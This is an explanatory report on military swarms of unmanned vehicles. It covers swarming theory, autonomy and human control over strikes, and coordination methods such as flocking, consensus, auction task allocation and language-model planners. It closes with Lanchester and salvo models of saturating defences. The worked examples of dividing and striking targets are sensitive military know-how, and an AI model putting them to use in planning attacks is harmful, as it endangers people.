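# Swarms of Unmanned Vehicles in War and the Question of Human Control

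## What a swarm of unmanned vehicles is

A military swarm is a group of unmanned vehicles that exchange information and adjust their shared task without a person commanding each one. The vehicles may fly, drive, sail or dive. One person, the swarm commander, gives the group a job, such as searching a valley or escorting a ship. Software divides the job among the vehicles and divides it again when something changes. The idea has moved from think-tank reports into the structure of armed forces. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the deadlines that Pentagon leaders set for a new American command, two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed it.

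In everyday use, "swarm" means any large number of drones in the air at once, whether or not they coordinate. Coordination matters because some drones will be lost. Suppose a hundred drones attack fifty parked trucks, two drones to a truck, and one hit destroys a truck. The defenders shoot down forty drones at random on the way in. If every drone flies a pre-programmed route to its own truck, about eight trucks survive because both drones sent to them were shot down. The other forty-two are destroyed, and about eighteen drones are wasted on trucks that another drone has already hit.

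If the drones tell each other which ones are still flying and divide up the trucks again, they destroy all fifty, because sixty drones are more than enough for fifty trucks.

Coordination added eight trucks to the forty-two that the attacker would have destroyed by numbers alone. The gain depends on how many drones the defenders destroy. If they destroy L of the hundred, the pre-programmed attack misses an average of 50 × L(L − 1)/(100 × 99) trucks, while the coordinated attack destroys all fifty or, if fewer than fifty drones survive, one truck per surviving drone. The gain from coordination peaks at about twelve trucks, when the defenders destroy half the drones, and is less than one truck when they destroy ten or ninety. Coordination also requires working radios, so if jamming (radio interference) blocks them, the coordinated drones do no better than the pre-programmed ones.

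The distinction holds even though real defenders do not shoot at random and real drones often miss. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and one of the best-known writers on the subject, made the same distinction in *Unleash the Swarm* (2015), writing that "a deluge is not a swarm."

### A ladder of coordination

The simplest kind of group is the unlinked salvo, in which many weapons are launched together but do not coordinate in flight. The familiar example is Russia's raids on Ukrainian cities with Shahed one-way attack drones, which in their basic form fly to coordinates that a crew loads before launch. A planner can time such weapons to arrive together from several sides, but once in the air they do not adjust if one is lost.

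At the next level of coordination, the attacker arranges before launch how the weapons will divide the targets. Britain's Brimstone, an air-launched anti-armour missile, works roughly this way. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, the crew can program the original version to search a set area, or "kill box", and to find and strike vehicles inside it. In September 2011 Royal Air Force Tornados fired some two dozen Brimstones at a concentration of armoured vehicles near Sebha in Libya, the first salvo of the kind in combat. The British government's *RAF conducts precision strikes over Libya* (2011) explains that radar guides each missile to a separate target. Observers saw seven or eight vehicles on fire, and the damage assessment was still going on. This shows that the method worked at least in part, but gives little evidence of how evenly the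 missiles were spread across the targets.

Accounts differ on how Brimstone missiles avoid hitting the same target. Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist at the Royal United Services Institute in London, says in RUSI's *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots* that they "communicate between each other". If that is right, Brimstone belongs higher on the ladder, because a missile that changes its target on a signal from its neighbour is doing what a swarm does. The official account mentions only the radar. A fixed rule could also keep two missiles off the same target without any link between them, such as taking the third vehicle from the left or searching only the northern end of the box.

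In an operator-directed group, the vehicles steer themselves and a person directs them as a group. In 2014 the US Office of Naval Research had small uninhabited boats escort a ship in a mock strait transit on the James River in Virginia. Defense News' *Swarming the Battlefield* (2015), a commentary, stresses that a single sailor controlled several boats at once. Both the commentary and Scharre call the boats a swarm. Whether they meet the definition used here depends on how much the boats adjusted to one another and how much the sailor adjusted them, which is rarely clear from a public demonstration.

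In the most advanced swarms, the vehicles divide tasks among themselves. The usual example is the American test of October 2016, in which three F/A-18 fighters released 103 tiny Perdix drones over California. No human assigned the individual drones their places in the formation. The Cipher Brief's *Swarming the Battlefield* attributes their behaviour to a shared "hive-mind" and calls them semi-autonomous.

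The definition of a swarm does not specify where tasks are divided among the vehicles. In another article for War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, Scharre lists arrangements that range from a central planner that collects reports from every vehicle and assigns each one a task to vehicles that divide the tasks among themselves by voting or by bidding in an auction. Either can make a swarm, as long as no person has to command each vehicle. They fail differently because a drone under a central planner must be able to reach it, while drones that coordinate locally only need to reach their neighbours.

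More coordination does not always make a swarm a better weapon. If the targets stay put and the swarm loses few vehicles on the way, a good plan made before launch works as well as coordination during the attack. Coordination helps when the plan goes wrong, but it requires radio traffic that an enemy can detect or jam.

The same ladder applies to vehicles on land, on water and underwater, though radio hardly penetrates seawater, so submerged vehicles rely on slow acoustic signals. Members of a group can also differ from one another. Scharre's favourite example is the "swarmanoid", a laboratory project in which three kinds of robot, called eye-bots, hand-bots and foot-bots, solved problems together.

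### Swarming before the robots

The military theory of swarming began with human soldiers. In *Swarming and the Future of Conflict* (2000), a study for the American research organisation RAND, John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt described swarming as a structured way to strike from all directions by "pulsing" force or fire. Scattered units come together, hit, scatter, and come together again somewhere else. They had in mind platoon-sized "pods" of soldiers that would join in company-sized "clusters". Most of the formations above the company would disappear, and each pod would know much of what the top commander knew.

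They placed this in a history of four ways to fight, each of which needs more information than the one before. In a melee, everyone fights alone and can communicate by shouting. Massing keeps people in formation, which takes drill, signals and written orders. In manoeuvre, parts of an army move separately so that a large part of it can attack a small part of the enemy's. Swarming needs constant, fast and reliable links among all the units. Their examples of swarming range from Parthian and Mongol horsemen to the German U-boat packs of the Second World War. They also include civilians, such as the protesters who shut down the opening day of a World Trade Organization meeting in Seattle after organising over the internet for months.

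In the study, Arquilla and Ronfeldt mentioned unmanned aircraft in a parenthesis, listing them with precision-guided munitions and advanced communications among tools that already existed. They argued that armies lacked the right organisation and way of thinking. They acknowledged that their scheme depended on junior officers who could think like senior ones, and they expected that a swarming force fighting at close quarters would often come near to an uncontrolled melee.

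Sean Edwards looked for evidence in the companion study, *Swarming on the Battlefield* (2000). He counted a battle as swarming if five or more units, acting at least partly on their own, converged on one enemy force from most directions, and if the attacker had intended this from the start. The requirement of intent excludes the German Blitzkrieg, in which armoured columns broke through at one place and then encircled the enemy. Edwards compared ten cases, from the Scythian horse archers who fought Alexander the Great in Central Asia to the Somali fighters who surrounded American commandos in Mogadishu in 1993.

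Edwards found that swarmers did well when they were hard to catch, when they knew more than the enemy about the situation, and, less importantly, when they could shoot from further away. They lost when the enemy took away their mobility. Alexander used one of his own units as bait to draw horse archers into a trap, and other commanders pinned swarmers against a river or a fort. Even successful swarmers sometimes could not defeat the enemy quickly.

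The ten battles were picked for their variety, so they can't be used to estimate how often swarming wins, and Edwards claimed only association, not cause. A later dissertation, Edwards (2004), raised the number of cases to 23, the latest being the fight between paramilitaries and American troops in Baghdad in 2003. The more lasting contribution may be the explanation of why large-scale swarming was so rare. Edwards argued that before about 1800 a commander could seldom control more than one body of soldiers, or more than about 3,000 men in it, because that was the largest crowd that could see and follow a single flag. Armies converging from far apart had no dependable way to arrive together. The Mongols, who had mounted messengers and usually left local decisions to local commanders, were the main exception.

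Edwards defines a swarm by the geometry of an attack, in which many units strike one target from all sides. Unlike the modern definition, this one does not require the units to exchange information. A salvo of unlinked drones that arrives from every direction comes close to meeting it, while a group of drones that divides up a search area and attacks nobody does not meet it at all. When one writer says that swarms have a long record of success and another says that nobody has yet used a true swarm in war, both may be right because they may be using different definitions.

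The idea spread to China, where Huo Dajun wrote of "networked swarming warfare" in 2003. RAND's commentary *Swarming* (2003) was still recommending small, agile, specialised teams to the American military and advising commanders to delegate much, but not all, of their authority.

### What unmanned vehicles changed

*Robotics on the Battlefield Part II: The Coming Swarm* (Scharre, 2014), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, focused on machines. CNAS (2014) announced that it would describe robots at work in the air, on the ground and at sea. Scharre argued that cooperating robots would bring more mass, intelligence, coordination and speed to the battlefield. He also argued that, because much of the technology would be widely available, the advantage would go to whichever military first learned to use it.

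Money was a large part of the motive for swarms. By Scharre's figures, the base budgets of the US Navy and Air Force grew by 22% and 27% after inflation between 2001 and 2008, yet the number of ships fell by 10% and aircraft by 20%, because each new ship or aircraft cost so much more than the last. Cheap unmanned vehicles offered a way back to large numbers. This argument for mass would equally justify buying many drones that are not linked to one another.

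The argument for coordination came from the RAND theory. In a 2015 essay, Scharre uses the same four ways of fighting and argues that swarming is hard for people but natural for machines. A larger unit can easily defeat a scattered one that loses touch with the others, so whoever commands a swarm must be willing to lose some of its members. Routinely accepting such losses would be terrible with platoons but tolerable with cheap drones. A swarm must also share and process information quickly, which computers do well.

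Staffing was another reason. If each vehicle needs its own remote pilot, a force of thousands needs thousands of pilots. The war in Ukraine has since shown that this burden is heavy. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), count three to six people behind a single FPV drone, a small drone that a pilot flies through its camera. They list a pilot, someone to watch the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer for the payload, and a commander who decides whether to attack.

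These were arguments about what robots ought to be good at, and Scharre said that concepts for fighting with swarms were largely unexplored. The analogy with human swarms also fails in an important respect. Arquilla and Ronfeldt wanted to push decisions down to a junior officer, who is trained, understands the commander's intent, can refuse an unlawful order and can stand trial for a bad decision. In a robot swarm, software makes some of those decisions. Scharre's answer was that people would still command "at the mission level", but he left open what they would know.

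### Autonomy and the place of the human

A machine is autonomous in a particular task if it carries out that task without human input. The task must be specified because a drone may hold itself steady in the wind without help while a pilot chooses everything it attacks. Bondar and Mande distinguish autonomy aboard a vehicle (planning a route, navigating without satellites, recognising a target) from autonomy in orchestration software, which combines sensor data from many vehicles and assigns tasks among them. They judged in 2026 that no country had fielded a drone that could go from being given a goal to striking a target on its own, though Russia's V2U came closest. A swarm's coordination can come from either level, so vehicles with little autonomy of their own may still behave like a swarm under capable software.

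How much a person decides is separate from how the vehicles coordinate. Writers on the subject distinguish three arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person approves each attack. With a human on the loop, the system can attack unless the person supervising it steps in. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves or supervises the attacks. For example, if twelve drones find a column of trucks with a human in the loop, they circle until someone approves each strike. With a human on the loop, they begin to attack while someone watches a screen with a stop button. With a human out of the loop, they attack, and the commander who launched them learns the result later. The drones may divide the trucks among themselves by the same method in all three cases.

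American doctrine has been shifting along this scale. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes a revised targeting manual that moves from systems in which humans initiate actions to systems in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. Asked about it, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless "critical" is read narrowly.

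An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This definition follows the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive also requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and President Trump has ordered an update to it, according to *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast. Bondar and Mande want the definition to include orchestration software as well as the munition. Tan (2026) begins *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* by observing that no one can agree on what the term means. The basic definition is enough for this report.

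Under that wording, a swarm need not be an autonomous weapon. The Perdix drones carried no weapons. An armed swarm could search a district, divide the area among its vehicles, and keep watch on whatever it found, while still needing a person to approve each strike.

Autonomous weapons, in turn, need not be swarms. A single Brimstone missile in a kill box chooses which vehicle to attack without help from other missiles. The Phalanx, an older weapon, is a rapid-firing gun that is fixed to a ship to protect it from incoming missiles and does not coordinate with other vehicles. Watts notes in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a submission to the British Parliament, that it can reportedly track six targets at once and that in its automatic mode it detects, tracks and engages them by itself.

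The two ideas are hard to separate in one common arrangement. A commander orders a swarm to destroy a column of trucks, and the software assigns drones to trucks, then reassigns them when some drones are lost or another vehicle joins the column. The commander selected the column, but whether the commander also selected the vehicle that joined later depends on how one reads "select". This question comes up far more often with a swarm than with a single missile, because a swarm keeps revising its own plan.

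### What people claim for swarms, and against them

Advocates say that swarms overwhelm defences. Scharre describes waves of attackers arriving from several directions at once until the defence has more targets than it can engage, which is known as saturation. Numbers alone can saturate a defence, and an attacker that gets through does the same damage whether or not it exchanged messages with the others on the way. A successful mass attack is therefore evidence that swarming helps only if an uncoordinated salvo of the same size and quality would have done worse, and very few accounts of drone attacks make that comparison.

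Advocates also say that one person can control a large group, because the person commands the mission and leaves the details to the machines. Some people who build unmanned aircraft doubt this. Steve Fendley of the American drone maker Kratos told Inside Unmanned Systems' *Future Force* that "true swarming is non-deterministic", meaning that no human can work out beforehand exactly what each machine will do, and said that Kratos therefore had little interest in pursuing it. He acknowledged that designers can try to put guardrails on such behaviour. The disagreement is partly about what control requires. A commander may be able to direct a swarm to a destination without predicting each machine's path, but one who has to answer for an attack may need to know much more than where the swarm will end up.

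Critics add that swarms make escalation more likely. The faster machines react, the less time leaders have to find out whether an attack was deliberate, and two swarms responding to each other could start a clash that neither side ordered. Governments may also take risks with unmanned vehicles that they would not take with crews. But the absence of a crew can also reduce the risk of escalation, because nobody has to be rescued if a vehicle is shot down. After Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, the United States sent 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel to bring back its two-person crew, as Bondar and Mande recount.

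## How the vehicles coordinate with one another

The companies that build military swarms publish little about their software, but the basic methods are public. Most come from robotics and control engineering, and one comes from computer animation. They address problems that any swarm has to solve: moving together without colliding, agreeing on what the sensors have found, and dividing the work.

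### Flocking

In the 1980s Craig Reynolds wanted to animate a flock of birds without drawing a path for each bird. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, gave every simulated bird, or "boid", the same three rules. Separation steers a boid away from a neighbour that is too close. Alignment brings its speed and heading towards those of nearby boids. Cohesion steers it towards their average position. (These are today's names. Reynolds called the rules collision avoidance, velocity matching and flock centering.)

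Boids that start near one another soon form a flock, although their programs contain no description of a flock. A boid in the middle has neighbours on every side, so their average position is close to its own and cohesion barely moves it. A boid at the edge has all its neighbours on one side, so cohesion turns it inwards, which holds the flock together. Alignment spreads changes of direction across the flock, because when one boid swerves, its neighbours turn to match it, and then their neighbours do the same.

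When a flock meets a tree, it can split in two as boids pass on either side, each staying close to its own neighbours. No rule specifies the split. This is emergent behaviour, meaning group behaviour that arises from interactions among the members and is not written into any one of them. The halves may not rejoin, because, as Reynolds pointed out, if cohesion depends only on nearby boids, two flocks that drift far enough apart will no longer respond to each other. A swarm of vehicles could split in the same way, leaving its commander with two separate swarms.

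Sensible rules can also combine badly. Reynolds at first averaged the steering that the rules called for. If one rule called for a hard left turn and another for a hard right, the boid flew more or less straight ahead, perhaps into a wall that either turn would have avoided. He then ranked the rules instead, so that the boid's limited acceleration went first to avoiding collisions and the other rules were followed only with what was left.

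Each boid responds only to its neighbours. In an earlier version, every boid steered towards the centre of the whole flock, which made a scattered flock rush to one point all at once. A vehicle that responds only to its neighbours also need not do more work as the group grows. Reynolds argued that no animal in a large group can be paying attention to all the others, citing schools of herring 17 miles long with millions of fish.

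Steve Fendley of Kratos, quoted earlier, called true swarming non-deterministic. Reynolds's flock was deterministic, in that the same starting positions always produced the same flight. He still could not predict what it would do, and complained as deadlines approached that the boids "seem to have a mind of their own". A swarm can therefore surprise its designer even if its software contains no randomness. Real drones also face wind, sensor errors and an enemy, and never start from exactly the same positions twice.

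In *Swarm Robotics*, a 2020 study for the United Nations disarmament research institute UNIDIR, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method that explains how rules for individual robots produce the behaviour of the group. Designers often have to choose rules and run a simulation to see how the group behaves.

### Agreeing on an estimate

Consensus algorithms are an exception, because mathematics can show in advance where the group will end up. Vehicles use them to settle on a shared value, such as the position of a target or the time of an attack, while exchanging messages only with their neighbours. In the basic version, which Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007), in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, analysed, each vehicle repeatedly moves its estimate towards its neighbours':

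new estimate = old estimate + ε × (sum of the differences between each neighbour's estimate and its own)

The number ε sets how far the vehicle moves in each round. Suppose three drones, A, B and C, fly in a line above a road, and each estimates how far along the road a truck is. A and C are out of radio range of each other, but both can reach B. A, B and C estimate 3, 6 and 12 kilometres, and ε is one third.

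In the first round, A compares its estimate only with B's, which is 3 higher. A moves up by a third of that difference, from 3 to 4. B is 3 above A and 6 below C, a net difference of 3, so it moves up by 1, from 6 to 7. C is 6 above B, so it moves down by 2, from 12 to 10.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| After round 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| After round 2 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| After round 3 | 5.67 | 7 | 8.33 |

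The average is 7 in every round, and by the tenth round all three estimates are within a tenth of a kilometre of it. A's estimate now reflects C's reading, though A has never received a message from C.

Olfati-Saber and colleagues proved that this works whenever a chain of two-way links connects all the vehicles and ε is smaller than one divided by the largest number of neighbours any vehicle has. Here that limit is one half. If ε were 1, the drones would overcorrect, and their estimates would swing wider each time, going to 6, 9 and 6, then 9, 3 and 9, then 3, 15 and 3.

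The pattern of links determines how fast the vehicles agree. Olfati-Saber and colleagues report that in a network of 1,000 members with ten links each, replacing some links between near neighbours with random ones can raise the quantity that determines this speed by a factor of more than 1,500. But random links can be longer, and longer links are easier to jam because their signals arrive weaker.

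If the enemy shoots down B after the second round, A stays at 5 and C stays at 9, and they can never agree. If instead C's software sticks at 12 and ignores its neighbours, A and B will gradually move to 12 as well. A swarm commander could steer the group this way, by fixing one vehicle's value and letting the others follow, and so could an enemy who took over one vehicle. If two members stick at different values, the group can't agree.

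The vehicles can also agree on a wrong answer. If A and C were looking at two different trucks, the swarm would settle on a stretch of road with no truck on it.

The alignment rule in flocking is a form of consensus in which vehicles agree on a velocity. Vehicles can hold a formation in much the same way, with each one aiming for a set offset from its neighbours.

### Dividing the work by auction

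Vehicles that agree on the situation still have to decide which of them does what. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) combines bidding with consensus, so the vehicles need no auctioneer. Each vehicle bids for the task that suits it best. Neighbours then compare the best bids they have received for each task, and a vehicle that has been outbid drops its claim and bids for another. This continues until no two vehicles claim the same task.

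Suppose three drones have to search three areas, and each bids the number of minutes it needs to get there. The lowest bid wins.

| | North | Centre | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Drone B | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Drone C | 7 | 6 | 5 |

Drones A and B both bid for North, and drone C bids for South. When they exchange bids, A's 2 minutes beats B's 3 minutes, so B drops out and bids 4 minutes for Centre, which no other drone has claimed. A then flies to North, B to Centre and C to South.

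Then the enemy shoots down C on its way to South. C's messages stop, and after a set time A and B treat South as unclaimed and bid for it as a second task. Say that each area takes 10 minutes to search. A will finish North at minute 12 and needs 10 minutes to fly to South, so it bids 22. B will finish Centre at minute 14 and needs 6 minutes, so it bids 20 and wins. The search of South starts at minute 20 instead of minute 5, without anyone giving an order.

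C's silence is the weak point, because C may have been jammed and still be on its way, in which case two drones will search South. This wastes a few minutes in a search, but in an attack it could send a second warhead to a target that the first has already destroyed, or to people who have arrived there since. Messages that arrive late or out of step cause similar trouble. Johnson, Ponda and colleagues (2011), in *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments*, worked on a version of the auction for vehicles that communicate this way.

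This kind of auction does not always find the best plan. Suppose B has to fly around an air-defence gun to reach Centre, which takes 9 minutes instead of 4. A still wins North, because its bid of 2 minutes beats B's 3, and B is left with Centre. The three flights add up to 16 minutes. If A had taken Centre and B had taken North, the total would have been 13.

People set the swarm's priorities through the bidding formula, which in this example contains only flying time. A commander who thinks the truck is probably in South would have to add that to the formula, or the swarm would treat South like any other area.

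In *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (Meyer, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2022), the operator shades a map on a touchscreen to show which places matter most, and no robot is assigned an area. Each robot spends time in each place in proportion to the shading, allowing for the time the others have already spent there. If the operator gives North half the weight, the group should spend about half its time there whether it has three robots or two. Losing a robot thins out the search everywhere but leaves no area abandoned. However, the operator has no list of which robot will search South, or when.

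### Four command structures

A designer must also choose where decisions happen in the swarm. *Commanding the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015) lists four structures, from central control through hierarchy and consensus to purely local rules.

Central control requires the most radio traffic, because every report and order passes through one planner, often a member of the swarm. In a swarm of a hundred, a new plan takes 99 reports to the planner and 99 orders back, but the planner can find the 13-minute plan that the auction missed. A drone that loses its link can only finish its last task or follow a standing instruction, such as flying home. Losing the planner can cripple the whole swarm unless another vehicle takes over. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli mention simple rules for choosing a successor, such as the vehicle with the lowest tail number or the one flying highest, but these only work among vehicles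 that have the equipment to lead. A person can intervene more easily here than in any other structure, because the whole plan exists in one place before any vehicle acts on it, but an enemy who breaks into the planner can do the same.

A hierarchy divides the swarm into squads. With ten squads of ten, the swarm commander needs links to only ten leaders, and each leader needs links to nine vehicles nearby. A squad that loses contact with the commander can still work together. If the enemy destroys a squad's leader, the other nine vehicles have no leader until one of them takes over. Orders take longer to reach every vehicle as the swarm grows, and one expert whom Ekelhof and Persi Paoli interviewed thought the structure worked best in small groups. People can intervene at several levels and divide the work. Scharre suggests that one person could monitor the health of the vehicles while another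 sets goals and a third approves the use of force.

In consensus methods, such as the auction above, no vehicle is in charge. Neighbours exchange short messages over several rounds, so the swarm needs little bandwidth but has to keep communicating. Scattered losses do little harm as long as the remaining vehicles are all still connected, directly or through others. If jamming cuts the swarm in two, each half reaches its own agreement, and both may send a drone to the same target. A swarm commander can change the bidding formula or forbid a task through any vehicle still in contact.

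The commander can also require the vehicles to submit their plan and wait for an answer. Aircraft in CODE, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, recommend actions to a supervisor, who approves or rejects them or asks for more data. (CODE's manager does not consider it a swarm.) Designers of such a system must decide beforehand what the vehicles will do if jamming blocks the answer.

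Vehicles that follow purely local rules may not need radio. Drones can follow one another by camera, as birds do by eye, or respond to changes that other drones have made in their surroundings, as termites do when building. An enemy then has no messages to jam, and losing any one vehicle matters little.

Scharre compares this with the American paratroopers who landed scattered across Normandy in 1944 and fought effectively in small groups on guidance as simple as "run to the sounds of gunfire and shoot anyone not dressed like you." Such simple guidance is dangerous for drones because their software contains only the exceptions that somebody put into it, whereas a paratrooper understands without being told that the order does not cover French farmers.

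People control such a swarm mostly before launch, by setting its rules and limiting where and how long it operates. When the US Air Force began testing the Perdix drones, its planners asked for a flight plan for each one and had to learn to assign the whole group a box of airspace instead. In flight, a person could move a goal point ahead of the group, as Reynolds did with his boids. Scharre proposes simulated "pheromones" that make some places attractive to the drones and others repellent. Both methods need a working radio link. An article in War on the Rocks describes a hypothetical swarm whose drones stay coordinated over short-range links while jamming cuts them off from headquarters, and presents this as the advantage of a true swarm. The same ability that helps such a swarm win the fight also lets it carry on when its commander can't tell it to stop.

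Ekelhof and Persi Paoli ranked central control, hierarchy and two decentralised structures on resilience, predictability, speed, technical sophistication and the operator's influence. No structure ranked first on every criterion, and simpler ones were generally more predictable but less resilient. The researchers suggest that a force attacking air defences may care most about resilience and speed, while one attacking soft targets may care more about predictability. They based the rankings on their judgement, informed by interviews, rather than on measurements.

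Ekelhof and Persi Paoli also rate decentralised swarms as faster, meaning that they respond sooner to a person's order. Scharre expects central planning to be faster, but he means the time that the vehicles need to settle on a good solution.

In one of the decentralised structures in the UNIDIR study, each vehicle carries a library of ready-made behaviours, and a person chooses which one the swarm will run, much as an army relies on standard procedures. This is more predictable than free coordination, but it fails in situations that call for a behaviour nobody programmed.

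A swarm with no leader in its software can still depend on a central point in its radio network. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, who built a swarm at Northrop Grumman for a DARPA programme, compare the networks that swarms use in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023). Some rely on a central access point, like the router in a house. Two drones flying side by side can then exchange messages only if both can reach the access point, and among buildings they often cannot. Another team in the same programme found that this raised the risk of collisions. Northrop Grumman chose a mesh network, in which drones communicate directly and pass on messages for one another. The robots that Meyer and colleagues tested outdoors each planned their own movements, but their messages went through a single base station, which an enemy could attack in a swarm built the same way.

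Practical systems mix these structures. A swarm might choose its route by following a leader, share its sensor data by consensus and leave the spacing between vehicles to local rules. The label "centralised" or "decentralised" may therefore apply to only some of its decisions.

### Learned coordination

In all of these methods a person writes the rules, but in multi-agent reinforcement learning a training program develops them. Designers simulate the swarm a great many times and score each run, for example by the area searched minus a penalty for every vehicle lost. A neural network controls each vehicle based on what the vehicle senses and what its neighbours send it. The training program repeatedly adjusts the networks to make actions that led to high scores more likely.

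Reynolds chose rules for the individual and waited to see what the group would do. With reinforcement learning, designers start instead with what they want from the group, and training searches for individual behaviour that produces it. This works without a general theory linking the two, but it doesn't explain the resulting behaviour. In the auction, anyone can look up the bids and see that B went to South because it bid 20 and A bid 22, whereas in a trained swarm the reason lies in thousands or millions of numerical settings and in how the other vehicles' networks respond.

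The vehicles may have adapted to one another's habits during training, so new software on some of them could change how the others behave. If the training score penalizes losses too heavily, the swarm may also learn to stay in safe areas where it finds nothing.

It is hard to tell how far armed forces have taken this. In September 2026 Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, summarised an article by the research institute of CETC, a state-owned electronics company. According to CETC, Chinese swarms have moved from fixed programming to improving through reinforcement learning, and large groups of fixed-wing drones can change formation and reallocate tasks on their own. CETC acknowledged that swarms cannot yet keep learning in operation entirely on their own, and that inventing tactics against an opponent is still at the research stage. The article gives no measurements. The admissions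 are easier to believe than the claimed achievements, though a research institute has reason to mention problems that still need funding.

### Language models as planners

In 2020 Ekelhof and Persi Paoli reported that researchers could order a swarm to go to an area, look for red things and form a boundary around them, but only after a programmer had defined "red thing" and "boundary". They could not give it an order like "take that hill". Large language models can now turn ordinary sentences into sequences of commands for robots.

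In *Drone-Megaddon 2026*, Krishnan and Ting (2026) propose a design with three AI layers for a person who directs several drones from a map on a screen, as in a strategy game. In the system they built in 2014, drones sent to the same point would collide unless the software added a small random offset to each destination. In the new design, the first layer turns the operator's words into commands, the second searches a drone's video for whatever the operator mentioned, and the third gives each drone its own place at the destination. The paper reports no test results for this design.

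Krishnan and Ting considered and rejected a single model that would take in speech and video and issue the commands. If the order "follow the red sedan" went wrong, the operator could not tell whether the model had misread the sentence, tracked the wrong car or put the drones in the wrong places. With separate layers, an operator can see which one failed. The layered design also keeps the short, standard commands of the 2014 system, which people can log and check.

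Even with separate layers, it is harder to inspect how the system interprets an order than it was with older swarms, where someone could read the definition of "red thing" in the code. A language model interprets the phrase afresh each time, and a small change in wording can change the result. The proposed system checks each command against the map and the drones that the operator has selected. This should catch an order to a drone that nobody selected, but not a valid order to follow the wrong red car. The operator might catch that mistake by reading the commands before they go out, but that is much easier with three drones than with fifty.

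## Mathematical models of overwhelming a defence

Whether an attack gets through depends first on how many vehicles arrive and how many the defence can stop. Analysts have written equations for this since the First World War. Most of these equations leave out coordination, so they show how much an attacker gains from numbers alone, and a separate calculation can then show what coordination adds.

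### Lanchester's square law

In 1914 the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published a series of articles on aircraft in war. Taylor (1985), in *Tactical Concentration and Surprise-in Theory*, notes that people remember them mainly for one formula, the "n-square law". Lanchester pictured two forces that fire aimed shots at each other until one of them is gone. Slavík and Švígler (2026), in *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields*, call the forces red and green and write:

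rate of change of R = −g × G

rate of change of G = −r × R

R and G are the numbers of red and green units still fighting. Each red unit destroys r green units per minute, and each green unit destroys g red units per minute, where r and g are constants. Each side's losses depend only on how many enemies are shooting at it.

It follows that the quantity r × R² − g × G² stays the same during the fight. (Its rate of change is 2rR × (−gG) − 2gG × (−rR), and the two terms cancel.) If it is positive at the start, it is still positive at the end, when only one side is left, so that side must be red. A force's strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers.

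If 100 red units fight 50 green ones with equal weapons, red destroys all 50 and has √(100² − 50²), or about 87, units left. If green has 100 units but sends them in two groups of 50, one after the other, red has about 87 left after the first group and about 71 after the second, although the two sides started with equal numbers.

In Lanchester's model, a force's strength is proportional to the effectiveness of its weapons but to the square of its numbers. Watkins, an economist at San José State University, retells Lanchester's example of a machine gunner who is as effective as sixteen riflemen. It takes 250 such gunners to replace 1,000 riflemen, not 63, because 16 × 250² equals 1,000². By the same calculation, cheap drones that are a quarter as effective as their rivals need only twice the numbers to match them.

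A force that is too small achieves very little. Against 100 equal opponents, 50 units destroy only 13 before they are wiped out. Slavík and Švígler studied how a commander should split a force among several separate battles to destroy as many enemies as possible. They found that in all but at most one battle, the commander should send either nothing or exactly enough to wipe out the enemy there. The difficulty is choosing which battles to win, and they proved that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly.

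The law describes real air combat badly. Horwood, MacKay and Price (2014), in *Concentration and Asymmetry in Air Combat*, tested it on several air campaigns, including the Battle of Britain, and found that the data did not follow it. They also found that attack and defence were asymmetric, and that a defence could be effective without large numbers.

Lanchester's equations fit one-way attack drones poorly, because they assume that a unit which survives one minute will shoot again in the next, whereas a one-way drone strikes once and is destroyed. In *Aircraft in Warfare*, which collects his 1914 articles, Lanchester considered a similar attack by a pilot willing to ram a Zeppelin. The airship's gunners would have only moments to hit a machine diving at about 150 miles per hour, and he concluded that no defence was possible. He left open whether enough airmen would volunteer.

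### The salvo equation

Wayne Hughes, a retired US Navy captain at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, wanted a model for ships that fire missiles at one another. Missiles arrive in a pulse, so he replaced the steady exchange of fire with a single subtraction. Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, gives the equations for two forces, A and B:

ΔB = (αA − b₃B) / b₁

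ΔA = (βB − a₃A) / a₁

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A, B | Number of ships in each force |
| α, β | Accurate missiles that each A ship, or each B ship, fires in one salvo |
| a₃, b₃ | Accurate missiles that each A ship, or each B ship, can shoot down |
| a₁, b₁ | Hits that put one A ship, or one B ship, out of action |
| ΔA, ΔB | Ships that the other side's salvo puts out of action |

The part in brackets is the number of missiles that get through. If it is negative, the defence has stopped every missile and the damage is zero.

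A one-way drone can be treated as a missile that launches itself, so α is 1 and A is the number of drones. Suppose they attack four ships that can each shoot down three drones, so the defence can stop 12. If 10 drones arrive together, none gets through. If 20 arrive, there are 8 leakers (attackers that get past the defence), and if 40 arrive, there are 28. Doubling the attack from 20 to 40 multiplies the leakers by three and a half. If two hits put a ship out of action, 8 leakers are enough to disable all four, and the other 20 in the larger attack are wasted.

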